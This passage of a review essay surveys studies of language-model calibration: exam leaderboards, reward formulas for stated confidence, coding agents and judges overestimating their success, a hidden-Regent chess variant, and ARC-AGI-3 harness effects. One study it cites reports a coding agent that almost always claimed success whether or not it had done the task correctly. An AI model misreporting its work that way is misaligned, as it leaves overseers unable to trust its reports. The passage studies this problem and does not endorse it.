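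Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that a model's calibration on one test can be a poor guide to its calibration on another. It had the lowest ECE of the eleven models on LifeEval (0.025), but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.198.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. It has 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects, and the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration on them. The table combines results from Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard for the exam, the current leaderboard on Scale Labs' page, and Wikipedia's article on the exam, which lists named models as of May 2026. The calibration error is a root-mean-square version of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps. The last column shows what each model's error would be if it had the same accuracy but always reported 100 percent confidence.

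| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, current | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| First place, current | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

The leading entry's error has fallen from 50 to 39, but it is now closer to the error of a model that is always certain. The improvement seems to come from more right answers rather than lower confidence on the wrong ones. Better calibration is possible at this accuracy, since the current second-placed entry has an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with almost the same accuracy, has an error of 51. The same Gemini model had an ECE of only 0.086 on ConfidenceBench, where it answered 83 percent of questions correctly. Calibration results for the newest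 models are incomplete. For example, Scale Labs lists Sonnet 5.5 with 46.1 percent accuracy but does not give its calibration error.

The organisers' choice of questions makes overconfidence look worse. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80 percent confidence and gets 200 of them wrong. On an exam built from those 200 questions, the same model would be 80 percent confident and never right. This selection probably contributed to the calibration errors above 80 that Scale Labs reports from the exam's launch. It should affect later models less because the organisers didn't use them to choose the questions, though later models may share some of the older models' mistakes.

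Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. According to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30 percent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those subjects make up about 18 percent of the exam, so such errors would affect roughly 5 percent of all questions. That is too few to explain a calibration error of 39.

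### Asking about effort instead

If models' stated confidence changes too little with difficulty, asking them a different question might get a more useful answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required, and their ability to do it.

Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On hard tasks, using the best rating for each model raised AUROC by an average of 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 points for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. But adding effort to confidence also improved predictions of failure, and effort kept some predictive value after the researchers controlled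 for response length and an outside estimate of difficulty. Larger models also gave lower effort ratings to the same tasks, so the ratings seem to reflect more than the wording of the task.

Effort was most informative on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. On factual recall, confidence and ability were more often the better measures, probably because a wrong fact can take no more effort to produce than a right one.

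Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence. That result is less secure because an effort rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability, and the comparison depends on how the researchers converted it into one.

In another test on hard tasks, the models could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28 percent right when it had to answer everything. Among the questions it chose to answer, it got 35 percent right when prompted to consider its confidence, 39 percent when prompted to consider effort, and 41.5 percent when prompted to consider confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3 Flash gained less than one percentage point from any of these prompts. Its ratings before answering helped predict which answers would be wrong, but it seldom declined the questions it would have got wrong.

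### What training does to confidence

Developers usually refine a chat model using human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident replies, this process may teach the chat model to report more confidence than it should.

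A simple case shows how such a bias would work. Suppose training rewards a low Brier score but adds a bonus of b × p for reporting confidence p. If the true chance of success is q, the expected reward is highest at

$$p = q + \frac{b}{2}$$

A bonus of 0.2 would therefore raise every reported confidence by 10 points, up to the limit of 100 percent. This would make models overconfident on easy questions too, except near that limit. But ten of the eleven models in Michael and colleagues' study were underconfident on the SAT passages, so a preference for confident-sounding text can't be the only influence on their confidence. It could explain a general excess of confidence, but the models' weak response to difficulty would then be a separate fault.

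Another possible cause is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticised, which rewards guessing because it doesn't penalise mistakes. It also does nothing to correct stated confidence, because a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average whether the model reports 30 percent confidence or 99.

A calibration reward makes the stated number count. One version gives a point for a right answer and then subtracts the squared error of the confidence. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are:

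$$R = y - (p-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model reports its true chance of success, and q² rises with that chance. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability. With a 30 percent chance of success, a report of 30 percent earns 0.09 on average and a report of 90 percent earns −0.27. Without the point for a right answer, the reward would consist only of the squared error, and a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

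The formula guarantees calibration only for a model that can estimate its chance of success, and only on the kinds of question it trains on. The two methods of this type in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* were poorly calibrated on factual questions outside their training.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer offer an explanation for such failures in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (2026). They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence after training tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option.

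Consistency is often a useful sign of accuracy, and the models learned to track it early in training. But a model that has learned a false fact may choose the same wrong option nearly every time, and its confidence will then be high if it is based on consistency. The ability to detect such errors developed later in training and was mostly limited to questions similar to the training questions. A developer who wants a model to have low confidence in its repeated mistakes about medicine would probably have to include medical questions in the training.

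## Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent that misjudges its chances of success may spend an hour on a task it can't finish and leave broken files behind, whereas a chatbot would give a wrong answer. The agent's success is also harder to predict, because it depends on dozens of steps, tool outputs, and often tests the agent never sees. In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published three experiments on how well language models predict their own success at coding.

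### Estimates before any code

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A model read each task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences. The model attempted the tasks separately from making these estimates. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chance of success.

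Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones and no better at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at these predictions, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

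### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row. Correct code earned a dollar, incorrect code cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined, and it learned the result if it accepted. Earlier jobs stayed in its context, and its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

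To make the odds even, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every task, or declined every task, would break even on average. One that told the two kinds apart perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer. Leaving out the tasks that only some models solved probably made the two kinds easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

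The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

Sonnet 3.5 didn't get better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, because its AUROC did not improve. Its profit rose because it declined more work. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable jobs and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer in dollars is:

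$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

A model that accepts every job earns nothing, however well its confidence ranks them. With the same ranking, a model that accepts only the jobs it is more confident about might take 70 percent of the solvable jobs and 30 percent of the unsolvable ones, and earn 20 cents per offer. Declining jobs at random would reduce both percentages equally and earn nothing. Sonnet 3.5 must therefore have had some ability to rank the jobs from the start, and it began to profit once it became more selective.

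The models' stated confidence fell much less than their acceptance rates. Even after eight offers, every model's average estimate was above the true success rate of 50 percent. Barkan and colleagues explain the difference by risk aversion. When gains and losses are equal, a job is worth taking at any chance of success above 50 percent, but the models required a higher chance. A small drop in confidence could therefore lead them to decline many jobs. This caution partly offset their overconfidence.

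The experiment gave the models feedback only on the jobs they accepted. A model could learn from failures that it had accepted jobs too readily, but it got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded at the jobs it declined.

### Estimates during and after longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. Five OpenAI and five Claude models worked on them with a limited number of tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of fixing the problem, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

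Most models' estimates didn't improve as they got to know each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better in their final estimates than in those made after the first call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two grew early and later narrowed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

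Two months later, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks, chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in about four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The second agent could read files but couldn't change them or run code. It always saw the task and the existing code, and in some tests it also saw part of the first agent's run or the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

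| Average estimate (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the work | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| **True success rate** | **35** | **22** | **27** |

After the work, all three judges were overconfident by at least 34 percentage points. They were also poor at telling good patches from bad ones:

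| AUROC (95% interval) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All three judges were slightly worse at ranking the tasks after seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the judge more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. On one task, about a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success rose from 45 percent before the work to 82 percent after it, and the patch failed. Each agent solved only 22 to 35 tasks, so the intervals are wide. The study is large enough to establish the overconfidence, but not to show that seeing a patch makes the ranking worse.

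These estimates would be little help to someone deciding which patches to accept. The estimates made after the work had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Reporting each agent's true success rate for every task would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A developer with a record of an agent's past success rate would have done better to use that number for every task.

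### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study became more confident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence fell during 97 percent of the Claude runs and 71 percent of the GPT runs, and it fell about as much on successes as on failures. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
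|---|---|---|
| Who gives the estimate | The agent doing the work | A separate agent built on the same model |
| What it sees | Its own work so far and the number of tool calls left | The task and part of another agent's run |
| What the prompt asks | How likely it is to fix the problem with the remaining calls | Whether the approach is sound, whether there are signs of confusion, and how likely success is |
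| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, which is harder |
| Claude models concerned | Sonnet | Opus 4.5 |

It probably matters who gives the estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents' stated confidence consistently too high, and suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it. A separate judge has no such commitment, and Kaddour and colleagues also prompted their judge to look for confusion.

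The judge may also have mistaken unfinished work for failed work. Claude's average estimate was 17 percent three quarters of the way through, but 61 percent for the finished patches. If the judge had found real faults in the runs, its estimates should have stayed low. An agent partway through its own task, unlike the judge, can consider what it plans to do next. Harder tasks may have added to the difference, but neither study varied one factor at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

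The studies agree more on discrimination, at least for Claude. In both, the Claude models' confidence separated successes from failures less well late in a run than early on. Opus 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last, and its confidence dropped slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC instead rose from 0.49 to 0.64. For GPT and Claude, a rule that stopped a run when confidence fell would have stopped both successful and failing runs.

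### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for finished patches, which instructed the judge to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success. In one task, a patch that ultimately failed added a missing field to a book catalogue's search. With the ordinary prompt, the judge gave the patch 85 percent on the grounds that the one-line change looked right. The bug-finding prompt led to an estimate of 25 percent, because another part of the code would still leave the field out of the results.

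The new prompt lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points and cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But most of the patches were bad, so lowering every estimate by the same amount would improve calibration even if the judge had found no bugs at all. A useful review should lower confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones:

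| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop on successful patches (points) | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Drop on failed patches (points) | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's confidence by almost the same amount on successful and failed patches. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave far better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01, but only because the estimates ranked patches so weakly that scaling could pull nearly all of them close to the 35 percent success rate. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more on failed patches, which is an improvement if it holds up, but with so few successes neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The bug-finding review also cost more than twice as much,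 at 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

Asking several models didn't make the predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87 percent of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50 percent as a prediction of success. Only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent, so when the models agreed, they must nearly always have predicted success. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were right in 38 percent of those cases. Lower estimates would produce some of that improvement even without better judgement, because they let the models agree on failure, the more common outcome.

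Having one model review another's patches didn't remove the overconfidence either. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### What tools do to confidence

Kaddour and colleagues' judges couldn't run the code they reviewed. Running it might have revealed some mistakes, and tools that report errors seem to reduce overconfidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small, 3-billion-parameter model a web search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model without the tool, with instructions to use it, and after training to use it. The table shows each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

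| Average confidence in wrong answers (%) | No tool | Told to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web search) | 88 | 90 | 95 |
| HotpotQA (web search) | 86 | 91 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (Python) | 97 | 92 | 87 |
| MATH-500 (Python) | 97 | 91 | 89 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, and the model may take finding a page as evidence that its answer is right. An interpreter returns an error message when the code is faulty. This is plausible, but the experiment tested search only on facts and Python only on mathematics, so some of the difference could come from the subject. Confidence in mathematics started at 97 percent, so it had little room to rise. Even with a tool that reports errors, the model was at least 87 percent confident in its wrong answers.

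An interpreter also can't detect code that runs properly but does the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in business management software. The software rejected badly formed requests but accepted well-formed ones that were poor choices or broke company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly. In software repair, too, a patch may run without errors and still fail the project's tests.

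Xuan and colleagues then tried to remove the overconfidence through training. One of the rewards they used was the calibration reward from the previous section. On Natural Questions, it cut the small model's ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43 to 22 percent. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the reward giving right and wrong answers the same score when the model states zero confidence.

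The overlap weakens the incentive to get hard questions right. An honest model earns q² on average, where q is its chance of being right, so raising q from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.03 points. Xuan and colleagues' alternative gives every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero. With p as the stated confidence, y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the same weight β on both calibration terms, the reward is:

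$$R = y\,\bigl[1 + \beta\,(1-(1-p)^2)\bigr] - (1-y)\,\beta p^2$$

Honest reporting still maximizes the expected reward, which is now q + βq², so the same improvement adds more than 0.1 points. With this reward, accuracy rose slightly to 45.5 percent, but ECE fell only to 0.303. Training also reduced overconfidence on mathematics problems with the Python tool, though ECE stayed above 0.5 on the two sets of competition problems.

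### Using the record of the whole run

A developer can look for signs of failure in the record of a model's run instead of asking the model for a number. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* does this with calibrators that learn from the token probabilities of past runs. They use how those probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, their values at the beginning and end of the run, and the run's length. On graduate-level science questions, the calibrators had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.454 and 0.59 for the agent's stated confidence. The first and last steps were usually the most informative.

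Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested this approach independently on coding. Three small open models worked on shell commands, database queries and Python functions, with up to ten turns per task. In all nine combinations of model and task type, features of the whole run ranked successes above failures better than average token probability did:

| Source of confidence | AUROC, lowest to highest |
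|---|---|
| Average token probability, rescaled | 0.45–0.70 |
| Features of the whole run | 0.58–0.80 |
| Internal activations when choosing actions | 0.65–0.84 |

ECE alone would not have shown this advantage. For one model's Python tasks, rescaled token probability had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, because it gave roughly the average success rate for every run. The activations were the most informative source in eight of the nine combinations, but using them requires access to the model's internals, which companies generally don't give for their commercial models.

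Past runs can also help predict success without any training. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) retrieves earlier runs with known outcomes and uses them to estimate confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for a trained predictor that used features such as patch size. But the models in this test wrote each patch in a single call, so the results may not apply to agents that work through many steps.

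A system can achieve a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell when an attempt is going wrong. Recognising hard tasks helps a developer decide what to give an agent, but deciding whether to restart an attempt requires telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. He trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on text games and an online shopping task to predict at every step whether its run would succeed.

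On recorded runs, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86, probably because failed runs tend to be longer. After training on live runs of a household text game, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It was still much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

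### Newer models as judges

More recent models are still overconfident when they judge agents' work. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (October 2026) collected finished runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, mostly on harder tasks. They asked two other models to judge the runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released that July, and the open model Qwen-3.8 27B.

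On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business workflows, the agents succeeded 39 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECE of 0.58, close to the 0.61 that a judge certain of success every time would have had. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

King and colleagues' method splits the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims, such as "the bug is gone" and "nothing else broke". The judge links each claim to evidence in the run and estimates the chance that it is true. The overall confidence is the product of these estimates:

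$$\text{confidence} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

The table compares this method with simply asking the judge for its confidence in the whole run.

| Benchmark (success rate) | Judge | ECE, asked directly | ECE, separate claims | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, separate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (73%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
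| EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (49%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Some of the improvement in calibration comes from the multiplication itself. Five claims at 90 percent each give an overall confidence of 59 percent, which lowers an overconfident judge's estimate even if it has found nothing wrong. The product is also too low if the claims tend to be true or false together. In a separate test with Qwen, splitting the task into claims but asking for one overall estimate reduced ECE only from 0.38 to 0.35. Estimating a probability for each claim and multiplying them reduced it to 0.10, but AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 without the explicit list of claims.

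But lower confidence can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC rose on all three benchmarks. King and colleagues also report that their method keeps its advantage after temperature scaling.

The better method depends on how a developer will use the estimates. When Qwen judged patches that Claude Opus 4.7 had written in Claude Code, separate claims reduced ECE from 0.19 to 0.11 but also lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.54. The separate claims gave better decisions about whether to accept a patch at a given level of risk, but a team with time to check only the most doubtful patches by hand would probably have done better to ask Qwen directly.

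## Agents in games with unfamiliar rules

Coding agents mostly work with languages and kinds of software that were common in their training data. A game with newly invented rules is much less familiar to them. The game's software can also log every hidden fact, so a researcher can check exactly what the agent got wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant of this kind to compare language models' beliefs with the truth.

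### A royal piece that can change in secret

In Joshi's game, a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, the piece that currently holds royal status. The king is the Regent at first. From the fourth turn, a player may transfer royal status to any other piece before making a normal move, without the opponent being notified. The player may do so again after 15 more moves.

On each turn, the model chose a move and, in the same reply, listed the squares it thought most likely to hold the opponent's Regent. It gave each square a probability and assigned the rest to "some other piece". The software logged every transfer, so Joshi could compare these probabilities with the Regent's actual position after the game. The opponent was always the same simple program, which took no account of the model's beliefs.

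Most of the results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. When it captured a piece that it had given at least a 50 percent chance of being the Regent, the piece was the Regent in none of 22 cases in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second. If its confidence had been accurate, at least about 31 of the 62 captures would have hit the Regent.

Joshi also compared the model with a uniform guess, which gives every remaining enemy piece the same probability of being the Regent. The model's Brier score on captures was 0.1445, against 0.0203 for the uniform guess. The uniform guess scores better because captures rarely hit the Regent and the guess always assigns low probabilities. With 12 pieces left, it gives each one about 8 percent, so the penalty for a miss is (1/12)², or about 0.007. A model that gives the same piece 80 percent has a penalty of 0.64, about 90 times as large.

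### What could explain the misses

Captures are a poor way to find the Regent. While the king is still royal, the usual rules on check protect it from capture, so a capture can hit the Regent only after the opponent has transferred royal status. Joshi also notes that pieces open to capture are less likely to be the Regent. But these effects can explain only a small part of the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A random pick among 12 pieces would be right only 8 percent of the time, while the model's confidence was above 50 percent. A player who understood the rules would also have lowered their confidence to account for them.

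The model also did worse than the uniform guess when Joshi scored every square it listed, including those where it captured nothing. Once transfers were possible, its Brier score was higher than the uniform guess's by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

Finding the Regent may have been nearly impossible. The opposing program timed its transfers almost at random, and even a tracker with full access to the game's internal state didn't reliably beat the uniform guess. The model therefore can't be faulted for failing to find the Regent, but it was still overconfident, because a calibrated player would have spread its probability over many pieces.

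The result may also be due more to Flash-Lite than to hidden information. Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of the 15 models on ConfidenceBench. Joshi replies that a generally miscalibrated model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99 percent of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score on captures came from the high-confidence ones. This reply is weak because the Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes can dominate it. A model that is usually cautious and sometimes very sure, as Flash-Lite was on ConfidenceBench, would produce the same pattern on almost any task.

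Joshi tested four other model settings, but they supplied few high-confidence captures:

| Model (token limit per reply) | Right captures | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (4,096) | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini (4,096) | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (4,096) | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (16,384) | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (4,096) | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21–79% |

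For GPT-5 mini and for Gemini 3 Flash with the lower token limit, even the top of the interval is below 50 percent, though only just for Gemini, so both seem to have been overconfident too. The last two rows are compatible with either accurate confidence or severe overconfidence. They also can't show that a higher token limit helps, because one more correct capture out of 10 would move the result by 10 points. The intervals treat captures as independent, although several can come from one game and repeat the same mistake.

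The paper is a preprint by a single author, Joshi, who also ran the second batch, using a preregistered design. There is good evidence that Flash-Lite was often very sure of something it had almost no way of knowing, but too little to show that stronger models are better calibrated in this game or that hidden information caused the problem.

### Winning with the wrong belief

A game's result doesn't reveal this kind of overconfidence. In one game, Flash-Lite gave one square a 70 percent chance of holding the Regent, another 20 percent, and a third zero. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent.

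This can happen because a move may be good for several reasons. For example, capturing a knight weakens the opponent whether or not the knight is royal. Conversely, a perfectly calibrated player who gives each of ten pieces a 10 percent chance of being the Regent will usually miss it.

Calibration is also different from acting on one's stated beliefs. Joshi examined 91 captures that Flash-Lite made on turns when it had listed at least two possible squares for the Regent. The captured piece was on the list in only 24 cases (26 percent), about what chance would produce, so the model's stated beliefs seem to have had little influence on which pieces it captured. Its choices could still be rational, because the likeliest Regent may be out of reach and the prompt asked only for the leading candidates.

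Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts showed the opposite pattern. The models' estimates were too high, but their decisions broadly followed those estimates. Joshi also cites Pal and colleagues, who found that models' bets, tool use and responses to users' challenges often contradict the confidence they state when asked separately. Either problem matters to a developer who lets an agent act without approval whenever its confidence is high, because the agent may be wrong about its chances, or its stated confidence may have little to do with what it does next.

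Other common performance measures can also hide a model's failure to report its beliefs. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves, and its games were 28 times cheaper and 25 times faster than with reasoning on. But only 3.8 percent of its replies contained a usable set of probabilities. Joshi calls this the worst belief quality in the study, but the figure measures how often the model answered in the required form, not how accurate its beliefs were.

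### ARC-AGI-3 scores and what they leave out

A much larger test of unfamiliar rules has the same limitation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 original puzzle games, most of them private. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The game does not advance until the system moves.

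The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the system took, compared with a typical successful human player:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2$$

A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula doesn't include what the system expected to happen.

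Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. The best model at the March launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports later records of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent in the second harness, well above its best result in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3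 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

The games may also have been more familiar to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format was public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove that it happened.

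Neither the foundation's technical report nor its analysis of Astra includes a confidence measure, but recordings of the games show that models can win with mistaken beliefs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared each action with the model's written reasoning and found that models sometimes solved a level without learning how the game worked. In one example from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory. The win seemed to confirm the theory, and the model then got stuck repeating the same clicks.

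Asking for confidence before each level would reveal little about a system that nearly always wins. An agent that reported 100 percent every time would be almost perfectly calibrated with Astra's best results, though it would have been badly overconfident with the results from March. A more informative test would ask for predictions within a game, such as the probability that a particular click will move a block. Astra did something close to this in one maze game when ARC Prize gave it tools for running code. It wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened next.

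### Training an agent to predict failure

The agents in Hathidara's October 2026 experiments learned to predict whether the whole run would succeed. In live training, the agent attempted each task six times. The main calibration reward at each step was one minus the squared error of its stated confidence, measured against the run's final result.

An agent can do well on this reward by learning which tasks are hard. Suppose it succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task, always reporting 83 percent confidence, and in one of six at a hard task, always reporting 17 percent. Its confidence is calibrated, and its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. But its within-task AUROC, which compares successes only with failures at the same task, is 0.5, because it reports the same confidence for every attempt at a given task.

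The results on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, look much like this example. Over the first three steps, AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.689 before training to between 0.737 and 0.790 afterwards, depending on the version of the reward. Within-task AUROC went from 0.606 to between 0.585 and 0.661, with no significant improvement. Hathidara suggests this is because, when all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers confidence for that task at every step, regardless of how each attempt went.

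Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful runs, and training cut average confidence from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. An agent that reported 5.7 percent at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, where lower is better. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054, so the best did only a little better than that constant estimate.

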